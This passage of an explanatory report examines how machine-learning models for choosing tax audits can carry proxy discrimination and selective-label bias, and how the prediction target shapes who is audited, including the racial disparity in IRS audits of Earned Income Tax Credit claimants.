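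Family details often determine how much tax people owe or what they can claim. For example, an agency can hardly check a credit for children without knowing whose children they are. But the same detail may predict errors better for one group than for another. Elzayn and colleagues found suggestive evidence that features standing in for child custody or parental status differ by race in how well they predict. If so, a model can treat groups differently even if the feature reveals little about group membership.

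Names are useful for estimating race but have almost no legitimate use in predicting default. An agency needs them to match records but can remove them before training. Information that people have already inferred from names is harder to remove, such as an official's note that a taxpayer needs an interpreter.

### What counts as proxy discrimination

Researchers agree that proxy discrimination is a problem but define it differently. Tschantz compares their definitions by distinguishing how well a feature could reveal the protected trait, called its capacity, from whether the model uses the feature. For example, a photograph of a face reveals skin colour, but a model that only checks whether the eyes are open may not use that information.

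Some definitions require only that a variable be capable of revealing the protected trait. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses a logical definition, under which a feature's value is a proxy if you can deduce the protected trait from it and background knowledge. "Husband" is therefore a proxy for sex, but "lives in North" is not a proxy for ethnic origin, because half the residents don't belong to the minority. This definition is strict enough that it would miss most of the proxies that matter for tax.

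Counting every correlated feature as a proxy is too broad. Tschantz considers a test for the sickle-cell gene, which is more common in some races than in others. If a doctor uses the test to predict sickle-cell disease, it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, since the gene causes the disease.

Prince and Schwarcz avoid this by asking why the feature is useful. They distinguish three reasons a protected trait might predict an outcome:

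- The trait causes the outcome, as with the gene for Huntington's disease.
- The trait stands in for something hard to measure. Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, for instance, and insurers have had little direct data on careful driving.
- The trait stands in for something measurable that the model lacks. If a job requires tall people and the employer has no data on height, a model might favour men.

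In the last situation, better data can solve the problem. Suppose the minority in the second town defaults more only because more of its members run cash businesses. If the agency adds each taxpayer's line of business to the model, area no longer helps predict default. Prince and Schwarcz admit that telling these situations apart is immensely difficult in practice, and several can occur at once.

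Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model instead. They search for any intermediate calculation that is closely associated with the protected group and also affects the output. They measure the association with this formula:

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*)

*X* is the output of the intermediate calculation and *Z* is group membership. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once you know *Z*, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The result is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if *X* and *Z* are unrelated. For the North and South example it is only 0.11, even though flagging North affects the minority at four times the rate. An agency that chose its cut-off without working through an example like this could easily set it too high.

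The formula requires the association to run both ways. A full postcode may reveal ethnic origin, but it scores low because ethnic origin doesn't reveal the full postcode. If the model sorts postcodes into mostly Black and mostly white ones, the resulting category scores high. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way definition because a large enough set of features nearly always reveals group membership, so a one-way definition would rule out most models.

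Looking inside the model can also reveal a proxy that doesn't show up in its decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that favours postcodes where mostly white people live. To hide this, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in one and will probably refuse. Its approvals then show no link to race, but the model still sorts people by postcode. Not every proxy the method finds is wrongful, so Datta and colleagues leave people to decide which are acceptable.

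Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy by cause and effect. It has to be something that the protected trait influences, such as a name or the language spoken at home, and that people have decided should not affect the prediction. A model discriminates by proxy if changing the proxy, along with everything that depends on it, would change the prediction:

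P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*)) ≠ P(*R* | do(*P* = *p*′))

*R* is the prediction, *P* is the proxy, and "do" means that somebody sets its value instead of just observing it.

Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for traits that have an acceptable influence, which they call resolving variables. At the University of California, Berkeley, women once had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher. Choice of department is a resolving variable if you accept it as a fair explanation. The researchers prove that you can't always tell from statistics on predictions, outcomes and features whether a model discriminates in this sense, because two different causal stories can produce identical data.

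The definitions give different answers for the two towns:

| Definition | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz | Disparate impact only | Proxy discrimination |
| Datta and colleagues | Same measured proxy use as in the second town; people decide if it is acceptable | Same measured proxy use as in the first town; people decide if it is acceptable |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | Proxy discrimination if ethnic origin affects where people live and people count area as a proxy | The same |

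Tschantz objects to the causal definition of a proxy because a feature can reveal a trait without being caused by it. For example, an employer who wants to avoid high healthcare costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low healthcare costs and willingness to gather carts, but the low costs don't cause the willingness.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes comparing decision tools and preferring the one whose features have the weakest total proxy power, rather than looking for a fixed cut-off. Fagan accepts that this gets harder when two tools give similar but not identical results.

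Tschantz doubts that any precise definition of proxy discrimination will work in every case, since it would either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. For tax models, the distinction Prince and Schwarcz draw seems the most useful, because an agency can use it to tell whether it needs better data. It shouldn't be the only test, because compliant minority taxpayers in the first town are flagged about as often as those in the second, and they are still audited even if the rule has a better explanation.

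### When a proxy is also a good predictor

Accuracy alone can't settle whether a feature belongs in the model. Area improves the predictions in both towns, including the one where it works only as a proxy. Agencies often reply that a feature belongs because it predicts default, whatever else it reveals. This argument has some force, since Barocas and Selbst, whom *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes, accept that genuinely relevant criteria can also be reliable proxies, and that removing them makes decisions less accurate.

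The usual test of whether a disputed feature stands in for a protected group is to add the protected characteristic to the model temporarily. If the feature's effect then shrinks or disappears, it was standing in for the group.

With two areas you can do the calculation by hand. Let *a* be the real effect of living in North, *g* the effect of belonging to the minority, and *s* the minority's share of each area. Without the group column, the gap in default between the areas is:

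gap = *a* + *g* × (*s*<sub>North</sub> − *s*<sub>South</sub>)

The minority makes up 50% of North and 7.1% of South, so the last bracket is 0.429. The table includes a third town where area and group each raise default by three percentage points:

| | Gap between areas without the group column | Effect of area with the group column |
|---|---|---|
| First town | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Second town | 2.6 points | 0 |
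| Third town | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |

The agency is right that area is a real predictor in the first town, but wrong in the second. The third town, where most of the effect is real but 30% of it comes from the group, is probably closest to real life.

American insurers use credit scores to set premiums for car and home insurance. Minority and low-income customers tend to have lower scores, and critics say the scores stand in for race and income. Insurers reply that the scores measure how careful people are. Prince and Schwarcz think much of the available evidence supports the insurers, and they cite a study of one insurer which found that its scores did not work as a proxy for income. Schwarcz co-wrote that study, and its result for income doesn't settle the question for race.

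Vamossy found that more accurate models of consumer credit risk can improve access to credit for disadvantaged groups. A tax agency would have to check whether the same benefit holds for predicting tax default, where a high score leads to an audit rather than a refused loan.

The test can't show which of two features is the proxy when both predict the outcome equally well. In Tschantz's example, a common kind of regression gives either feature a weight of 1 when it is used alone and gives each a weight of 0.5 when both are used. Each therefore looks like a proxy for the other, and someone who knows the subject has to decide which one is. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so the agency has to compare how much the network's predictions change instead.

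The test's result also depends on the labels. If auditors looked harder at the minority in the past, the difference in default that the test finds may partly reflect a difference in auditing. The test also requires data on who belongs to the group, at least for a sample of taxpayers. An agency that has deleted that column has to get the data another way, for example by asking volunteers or estimating group membership from names and addresses.

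## How past audits and the choice of target skew the scores

An agency knows who underreported only among the taxpayers it chose to audit. This is the selective labels problem, which also affected the study of Californian restaurants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have come to court.

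When a model predicts underreporting, its scores can reproduce the habits of past auditors, a problem that models of filing and payment default mostly avoid.

### Two areas with the same rate of default

Suppose East and West have 5,000 taxpayers each, and 10% of those in each area underreport. Last year the agency audited 800 people in East and 200 in West, chosen at random within each area. It found 80 underreporters in East and 20 in West.

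The programmers need a label for everyone, and the easy choice is to label unaudited people as compliant. The recorded default rate is then 1.6% in East (80 of 5,000) and 0.4% in West (20 of 5,000). A model trained on these labels will rate people in East as four times as risky, although the true default rates are equal.

If the agency divides the next 1,000 audits in proportion to the scores, East gets 800 again and West gets 200. Auditors again find about 80 underreporters in East and 20 in West, which seems to confirm the model. If the agency instead audits the 1,000 people with the highest scores, all of them could be in East. Recorded default would then be about 2% in East and zero in West, because nobody in West was audited.

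With 800 audits in East and 200 in West, the agency checks 16% of compliant taxpayers in East and 4% in West. If most people in East belong to an ethnic minority, members of that minority face far more audits even though they are no more likely to default.

*Refining public policies with machine learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Mittal, Reich and Mahajan that gave firms that had passed an audit the same label as firms that nobody had audited. The model used data on about 300,000 firms in Delhi, of which 538 were known frauds.

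### Training only on audited taxpayers

Leaving unaudited people out of the training data makes recorded default 10% in both areas (80 of 800 and 20 of 200), which is correct. This fix works here only because the agency chose whom to audit at random within each area, whereas auditors usually pick the returns that look worst.

Suppose they do. With 200 audits in West, they audit only the most suspicious returns and find 60 underreporters. With 800 audits in East, they also audit less suspicious returns and find 120.

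| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of default | 10% | 10% |
| Audits | 800 | 200 |
| Underreporters found | 120 | 60 |
| Recorded default if unaudited people count as compliant | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Recorded default among audited people only | 15% | 30% |

From the same audits, one method makes East look twice as risky as West and the other makes it look half as risky.

Statisticians can correct for this if they know enough about how auditors chose. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives two conditions:

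*D* ⊥ *Y* | *X*, *U*

P(*D* = 1 | *X*, *U*) > 0

*D* is 1 if the agency audited the person, *Y* is the true outcome, *X* is the set of features in the data, and *U* is anything else that affected the choice of whom to audit, such as a tip from a former employee. The first condition requires that, among people with the same *X* and *U*, those audited are no more likely to default than the rest. The second requires that everyone had some chance of being audited.

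If the data include both *X* and *U*, standard methods can remove the bias. Usually the tip isn't in the data, and for that case *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial results, which narrow down an algorithm's possible performance but don't give a single figure.

The second condition fails if every audit goes to East. The model must then extrapolate from East to West, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation "will not necessarily be correct". Real agencies can come close to this. The IRS (2025) reports that its audit rate for pass-through entities (partnerships and similar businesses whose owners are generally taxed on the profits) fell from 4.4% in 2010 to 0.1% in 2017. A model trained on recent audits would have very little data about these businesses.

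### Improving Italian audits without random ones

Battaglini and colleagues tested how well a model can do using only ordinary audits. Their data included about 19 million returns from Italian sole proprietors for 2007 to 2012 and the results of 257,701 audits. The Italian revenue agency audits only about 2% of these returns. The researchers trained a random forest on 80% of the audited returns for 2007 to 2009 and tested it on the other 20%.

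The model was good at identifying unproductive audits. Dropping the 10% with the lowest predictions would have lost only 3.1% of the evasion that auditors detected. The 9% of audits with the lowest predicted recoveries brought in less than their cost of about €1,700 each, and four in five of them recovered nothing. These results are reliable because the outcome of every audit in the test is known.

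It is harder to show that the model can find better returns to audit instead. The Italian agency has five years to audit a return, so the researchers took audits from the first three years and replaced the worst 10% with the most promising returns it audited in years four and five. A return doesn't change after filing, so a late audit should find roughly what an earlier one would have. The swap raised detected evasion by 39%.

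This requires assuming that returns audited late are a fair stand-in for returns the agency could have chosen earlier, and that auditors' unrecorded reasons for choosing returns don't differ between early and late audits. In support, the researchers show that early and late audits found similar amounts of evasion when the predicted amount was the same. Officials also told them that the selection criteria don't change with the age of a return.

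That evidence supports comparing early audits with late ones, but it is of little use for judging the 98% of returns that nobody audited. An agency choosing returns in the third year couldn't limit its search to those its staff would pick later. If some of those later picks came from tips, 39% is too high. The agency also eventually audited all the replacements, so part of the gain would come only from finding the money sooner.

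Battaglini and colleagues also estimate that replacing the worst 10% of audits with average ones would raise detected evasion by 6.5%, which is a cautious figure. If the replacements are instead chosen from all returns, relying on the model's predictions for the unaudited ones, the estimated increase is 83%, which they call speculative. The estimate depends heavily on the unaudited returns, which have no audit results to check the predictions against.

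### Four targets and four taxpayers

Even perfect labels, unlike the altered ones in the Spanish income tax study, would leave the agency to decide what the model should predict. Here are four invented taxpayers:

| | Chance of owing more tax | Amount if so | Expected amount owed | Expected amount recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter with undeclared tips | 80% | €400 | €320 | €320 |
| Parent claiming a doubtful tax credit | 50% | €2,000 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
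| Consultant with doubtful expenses | 30% | €10,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Builder close to bankruptcy | 40% | €20,000 | €8,000 | €800 |

An agency with time for one audit will choose the waiter if its model predicts any underreporting, the builder if it predicts the amount owed, and the consultant if it predicts the amount recovered. If the model predicts only wrongly claimed credits, the agency will choose the parent. In the United States, a focus on credits affects racial differences in audit rates, which the next section covers.

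The Italian data show the difference between owed and recovered tax on a large scale. About 7% of audited taxpayers appealed, and another 37% neither paid nor appealed in time. The researchers trained one model to predict detected evasion and another to predict recovered evasion, and the two sets of predictions had a correlation of only 0.55. Choosing replacements by predicted detected evasion raised the amount detected by 39% but the amount recovered by only 10%. Choosing them by predicted recovered evasion raised the amount detected by 8% and the amount recovered by 29%.

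An agency can also train a model to predict how people will respond to an audit. In *Predicting the Deterrence Effect of Tax Audits*, Rabasco and Battiston (2023) trained models on 2,935 Italian audits to predict who would declare more income the following year. Declared income rose by an average of €14,461 among the taxpayers their model picked, but fell by an average of €205 among all audited taxpayers. The audits weren't random, so some of the people picked might have declared more without an audit. Rabasco and Battiston argue from the timing of the audits that the effect is real.

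### Whether Americans owe tax, and how much

The choice of target can decide which income groups an agency audits. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, using 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014. The audits came from the IRS's National Research Program, which selects returns by random sampling, so the study avoids selective labels.

The researchers trained their models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest, weighting the results to represent all taxpayers. Some models predicted whether a person had understated their tax by more than $200, and others predicted the amount. The researchers ranked the taxpayers using each model and simulated auditing the top 0.644% (about 1.1 million people), which was the average audit rate in those years.

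| Model | What it predicts | Tax found | Audits that found no more than $200 | Overlap with a perfect selection by amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether tax is owed | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest | Whether tax is owed | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
| Random forest | How much is owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
| Perfect knowledge | How much is owed | $29.4 billion | 0% | 100% |

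The random forest that predicted whether tax was owed made far fewer mistakes than linear discriminant analysis, a simple method similar to the one the IRS has used since the 1970s, but it found only half as much money. It selected nobody from the top fifth of earners and concentrated on people with middle and lower-middle incomes, although the random audits showed that both the share of people who misreport and the average amount they misreport rise with income.

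Black and colleagues suggest that misreporting by high earners is harder to predict. A model that ranks people by their probability of misreporting therefore tends to select those whose misreporting is easier to predict, even if they owe little. Predicting the amount owed rather than the probability moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the tax found.

It also meant more audits of compliant people. At these rates, about 262,000 of the people audited would have owed $200 or less, compared with 39,000 under the model that predicted whether tax was owed. An agency whose main priority was to spare compliant taxpayers would choose the latter model, even though it selects few rich people for audit.

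The researchers also tried forcing the random forest to treat income groups more equally, but this worked much less well than changing the target. When they required the model to catch the same share of misreporters in every group, the tax it found fell from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion, and it still selected too few of the highest earners.

But the audits chosen by predicted amount would cost about $500 million, four times what the researchers estimate the IRS spent on audits in an average year. Audits of the highest earners can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, which the IRS conducts by mail. When the researchers chose audits by the return on each dollar spent, nearly all of them fell on lower-income people, whichever model made the predictions.

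Audits by post are cheap partly because the IRS treats taxpayers who don't reply as non-compliant. Black and colleagues cite a study of such audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a credit for workers with low to moderate incomes. In up to 75% of them, the IRS found the taxpayer non-compliant because the reply was missing or inadequate, or because the mail was undeliverable. A model trained on these outcomes would partly learn to predict who doesn't answer letters.

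The researchers had no access to the IRS's actual models, so the study shows only what models like these would do. The IRS has built a prototype neural network for each target to score high-income people who control groups of businesses. One predicts whether an audit would change the person's tax, and the other predicts how much extra tax the audit would produce.

### Random audits and what they cost

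With random audits, an agency can learn about people whom its model would never select. They don't have to be spread evenly, as long as the agency knows each person's chance of selection, *p*. It can then divide each result, *r*, by that chance:

estimated total = Σ *r* / *p*

In the first version of the East and West example, each person in East had a 16% chance of being audited, so each underreporter found there counts as 6.25 people. In West the chance was 4%, so each counts as 25. This gives the correct estimate of 500 underreporters in each area (80 × 6.25 in East and 20 × 25 in West).

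*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS conducts about 15,000 random audits a year. The IRS trains its main scoring formula, the Discriminant Function, only on these audits, not on ordinary ones. This should largely protect the formula from the loop in the East and West example, though the IRS also selects returns in other ways.

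Random audits are a heavy burden on the people selected because they go through nearly the whole return line by line, while an ordinary audit looks at particular issues. Critics object that many of the people selected have done nothing wrong and that the IRS could instead look where it already knows there is a problem. The number of random audits has been falling, and the IRS is under pressure to cut it further.

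Henderson and colleagues tested whether an agency could get similar information from fewer random audits. They simulated audit selection for 2006 to 2014 using the IRS's random audits, so they knew the result for every return. Each year, a method could select 600 returns from more than 10,000. For the first two years, every method selected returns at random. After that, they trained a random forest on the results, with a year's delay, and used it to help choose the next audits. They left out neural networks because there was too little data.

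One of their methods, adaptive bin sampling, spends most of the audits on the returns with the highest predictions. It chooses the rest by a lottery in which riskier returns have better odds but every return has a known chance. The researchers compared the methods on the tax found and on how well each estimated average underreporting among all taxpayers:

| Method | Tax found | Audits that found less than $200 | Average bias of the estimate | Typical error of the estimate |
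|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| 10% random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 10.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 13.1% |

Making a tenth of the audits random cost about 5% of the revenue and led to about 11 more audits a year, out of 600, of people who owed little or nothing. Making all of them random would have led to about 100 more such audits. The revenue loss grew with the random share, and the tax found fell to $33.1 million when 40% of audits were random.

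Henderson and colleagues prefer adaptive bin sampling because its estimates are right on average, a property that American policy on measuring improper payments has emphasised. But in any one run, its estimate was typically off by about a third, a larger error than when the agency chose audits by the highest predictions. For an agency that wants a usable figure this year, combining a small random share of audits with a model's estimate did better in this test.

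The simulation also provides some evidence against the worst version of the feedback loop, in which the model keeps selecting one kind of taxpayer. Auditing only the taxpayers with the highest predictions found the most money, and the predictions were rough enough that the audited group stayed varied. But the model had started with two years of random audits, which many agencies don't have, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold with more taxpayers and a larger budget.

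In the simulation, models trained only on random audits found between $1.3 million and $6.2 million less than models that were also trained on the results of their own targeted audits. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the IRS could improve its selection by adding ordinary audits to the training data, but warn that this could worsen biases without careful correction.

Random selection doesn't correct for income that auditors can't find. Black and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the IRS's random audits miss some evasion by high earners. A model trained on those audits would score high earners too low.

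## Racial disparities in United States tax audits

The choice of what a model predicts can also change the racial makeup of the people an agency audits. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the IRS audits Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although it says it does not consider race or where taxpayers live.

Elzayn and colleagues, a team that included IRS and Treasury researchers, measured this gap for 2014. They used data on about 148 million returns, the results of 780,627 ordinary audits of those returns, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014. Because they could only estimate race, they give a lower and an upper figure for the main gaps.

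### Who the IRS audits

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. By the lower estimate, it audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the upper estimate, the gap was 1.34 points. Results for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 are similar, and the gap appears throughout the income distribution.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits people who claim it more than four times as often as people who don't (1.45% compared with 0.31%). But this explains only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates, while 70% to 73% of the gap arises among EITC claimants. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants. By the lower estimate, it audited about 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of others. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap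 was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points.

The 70% to 73% figure depends on how you divide up the gap, and other reasonable methods give anything from 32% to 83%. This may be why Elzayn and colleagues changed their wording. In their January 2023 working paper, they called differences among EITC claimants the main source of the disparity. In the July 2024 manuscript and the version published in 2025, they called these differences "an important driver". The range of 2.9 to 4.7 is the same in all three versions.

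Nearly all of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others comes from audits by post, as the two groups face in-person audits at roughly similar rates. The gap is widest among unmarried men who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit and have dependents, usually children. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a Government Accountability Office report, puts the audit rate for Black men in this group at about 14 times the rate for all taxpayers, compared with about six times for other men in the group.

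These differences could be fair if Black claimants simply owed more. To check, Elzayn and colleagues compared claimants who had underreported similar amounts. Ordinary audits can't show how much everyone underreported, so they combined them with the random audits using Bayes' rule:

P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(amount | race)

The first term on the right comes from ordinary audits, the second from the estimated audit rates, and the denominator from random audits. Suppose the IRS audits 3% of a group, 10% of those audited underreported by about $2,000, and random audits show that 5% of the whole group did. The audit rate for people in the group who underreported by about $2,000 is then 10% × 3% / 5%, or 6%.

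Black claimants tended to underreport more. But when the researchers sorted claimants into ten equal groups by the amount they had underreported, the audit rate was higher for Black claimants in every group. Among claimants who had underreported nothing, the audit rate was also higher for Black claimants.

### How the Dependent Database selects returns

The Dependent Database, the IRS system that checks returns against birth and custody records, selected about three quarters of the audited EITC returns for 2014. These audits account for 78.5% of the racial gap in audit rates among EITC claimants.

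The system first flags returns using rules that check details such as filing status, types of income, whether someone else has used the same identification number, and whether birth and custody records support the claim for a child. A model then gives each flagged return a risk score, and the IRS audits the returns with the highest scores until it has filled its quota. No official reviews the returns before this selection.

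From 2009 to 2024, the second model consisted of 44 rules that a computer had derived from past audits. Each rule had a confidence value for how strongly it predicted that an audit would change the return. The score combined the total of these values with the number of rules a return had triggered. GAO found that a return could score lower than another despite triggering all the same rules and more. This would happen if the score were an average, for example. A return that triggered one rule with a value of 0.9 would score 0.9, but triggering a second rule with a value of 0.5 would lower the score to 0.7.

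GAO also found that some of the system's risk scores vary by sex and have not changed since 2001. The system therefore uses one protected characteristic directly, though it doesn't use race. Scoring by sex could also affect the racial gap, since the gap is widest among unmarried men.

The first-stage rules encode expert knowledge. In 2024 the IRS replaced the 44-rule model with one based on modern machine learning. GAO doesn't name the method, so the new model isn't known to be a neural network. The model that produced the gap in the 2014 data isn't known to be one either.

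### Changing the target

The IRS uses the Dependent Database to look for people who claim refundable credits they aren't entitled to. If a refundable credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference in cash. Elzayn and colleagues simulated what would happen if the IRS looked for all underreported tax instead.

The researchers ranked the returns of randomly audited EITC claimants, selected from the top until they reached the real audit rate of 1.45%, and estimated the resulting audit rate for each race. They did this with four rankings. Two used the true audit results, which no agency could know in advance, and two used predictions from a random forest trained on largely the same information the IRS has.

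| Returns ranked by | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreporting | Share with a wrongly claimed dependent | Share with underreported business income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – | – | – |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 33.1% | 31.4% |
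| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 27.1% | 85.7% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 3.6% | 83.9% |

When the target was overclaimed credits, Black claimants faced more audits than others. When it was total underreporting, they faced fewer.

A model that predicts overclaimed credits can rank taxpayers differently from one that predicts total underreporting. For example, a roofer might earn $90,000 but declare $20,000, which makes him look poor enough for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). He owes another $18,000, of which $3,000 is credit he shouldn't have received. A warehouse worker might wrongly claim his live-in girlfriend's two children and owe $5,000, all of it from credits he shouldn't have received. The model that predicts overclaimed credits would rank the warehouse worker first, while the other would rank the roofer first. The law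 caps the credits (the largest EITC payment in 2014 was $6,143), but there is no cap on how much income a person can hide.

Black EITC claimants were less likely than other claimants to be in the top tenth of business income underreporters by amount (0.7% to 1.0%, compared with about 2%). They were more likely to wrongly claim dependents, doing so on 27% to 31% of returns, compared with 15% to 16% for other claimants.

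Elzayn and colleagues didn't study why these errors differ by race, but they suspect marriage rates contribute. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) explains that a married taxpayer can claim a stepchild, but an unmarried one can't claim a partner's child. The warehouse worker would have been entitled to claim the same two children if he had married their mother. Black Americans have lower marriage rates, so this rule affects them more often.

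The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the simulations can't prove that the target causes the real gap, but the evidence that it contributes is fairly strong. According to public documents, the Dependent Database is meant to find people who don't qualify for credits. The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the real audit rates, and the IRS's audits match predicted credit overclaims much better than they match predicted total underreporting.

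In the simulations, if the IRS selected audits entirely by predicted total underreporting, it would audit other claimants at 3.8 times the rate for Black claimants. This would reverse the present disparity and make it larger, so a complete switch would not equalize audit rates. True underreporting would justify a ratio of only 2.2. Elzayn and colleagues recommend moving towards predicted total underreporting "at least in part".

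### Records of parenthood and custody

The choice of target doesn't explain the whole gap. If the IRS knew exactly who had overclaimed credits and audited the worst cases, the gap among EITC claimants would be 1.08 percentage points. The model that predicted overclaims produced a gap of 1.75 points, and the real gap is 1.96, so prediction errors probably add to the number of Black claimants who face an audit.

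Some of these errors may come from features that serve as proxies for custody and parenthood. To claim a child for the EITC, a taxpayer must have a legally qualifying relationship to the child and live with the child for more than half the year. The IRS's records are only indirect evidence of whether a taxpayer meets these requirements.

Elzayn and colleagues found that information about the father was missing substantially more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers, while information about the mother was missing at roughly equal rates for each race. A birth record that names the father supports his claim to the child, so a father who is left out lacks that support even if he is equally entitled to make the claim. The researchers also found that the Dependent Database's measure of whether someone had wrongly claimed a child had errors that were unevenly distributed by race.

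A missing father in a birth record can therefore move more Black men up the ranking, even though it predicts race poorly. Elzayn and colleagues call their evidence suggestive because they couldn't publicly examine the IRS's full model. According to GAO, IRS researchers later reached a similar conclusion, finding that errors in estimating residence and relationships appear to raise the audit risk for Black claimants.

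TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, describes how the IRS worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' Social Security numbers that were missing from the records. This worked well for mothers, but many fathers' numbers are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

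The custody records have problems too. In 2011 the IRS found them too unreliable to justify correcting returns without an audit. It still uses them to select EITC returns for audits that hold up the refund, and officials told GAO that the records remain a strong indicator of risk.

### Objections to changing the audits

Black claimants overclaim credits more often, and defenders of the current approach can argue that a system that looks for overclaims should therefore select more of them. Elzayn and colleagues accept the difference but find it too small to explain the whole audit gap. Selecting audits with perfect knowledge of overclaims would produce only about 55% of the real gap, and the gap remains among claimants with similar overclaims. The IRS also doesn't have to look mainly for overclaimed credits.

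The IRS argues that EITC audits are cheap because they cover few issues and take little time, so it can do more of them. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost an average of $369.70 in staff time, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. If the IRS switched its target and kept the number of audits the same, the share of its EITC audits that examine returns with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the average audit would cost about $345 instead of $33.

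Elzayn and colleagues reply that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. Their averages support this, since each selected return would contain about $4,200 more underreporting and cost about $310 more in staff time to audit. But this assumes that the IRS has the extra money. On a fixed budget, it could do only about a tenth as many audits, and on these averages it would find about a sixth as much underreporting per dollar of staff time. The most promising business returns would yield more than the average, but probably not six times as much. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term.

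Audits that take little staff time can still burden taxpayers. About two thirds of EITC audits happen before the IRS pays the refund, so a family may wait months for money it is owed. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that in-person audits generally make people more compliant afterwards, while audits by post sometimes make them less so. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median. This weakens the case for concentrating audits on poorer taxpayers, but it doesn't show which EITC claimants the IRS should audit.

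A third argument is that the law requires the IRS to act on improper payments. For years, about a quarter of EITC spending has gone to people who weren't entitled to it or were paid too much. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the improper payment rate for all refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion. IRS officials told GAO that they must send the White House budget office an annual plan with targets for reducing such payments, and that EITC audits have been part of that plan.

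Elzayn and colleagues reply that the law on measuring improper payments requires a minimum number of random audits but doesn't set the number of ordinary ones. Congress also hasn't told the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other underreporting. This reading of the law seems right, but it understates the political pressure. The high EITC audit rate goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans agreed to preserve the credit's funding in return for stricter enforcement. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity reports that Congress, GAO and the inspector general later pushed the IRS to audit more EITC claimants.

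### What the IRS changed

The IRS began its own research in January 2023, when the working paper came out, and confirmed that the gap exists. Commissioner Danny Werfel publicly acknowledged the problem in May, and in September he wrote to Congress that the IRS would greatly reduce audits by mail of certain refundable credits. He said it would also change how it used information about where children live, test two other ways of selecting EITC returns, and publish the results.

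In an April 2024 report, GAO found problems with how the IRS judges its own audit selection. The IRS mainly uses the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a correction, and treats a low rate as a sign that it is auditing the right people. But it counts an audit as a change if the taxpayer doesn't reply before the refund goes out. Between 25% and 36% of Dependent Database audits ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

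Suppose the IRS audits 100 people in each of two groups, and 20 in each could prove their claims. In the first group, everyone replies, and 20% of audits end with no change. In the second, 10 of those 20 people never reply, so only 10% of audits end with no change. The second group looks less compliant, so if the IRS plans audits from past results, it may audit that group more often. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. However, officials told GAO that counting audits without a reply overstates noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others.

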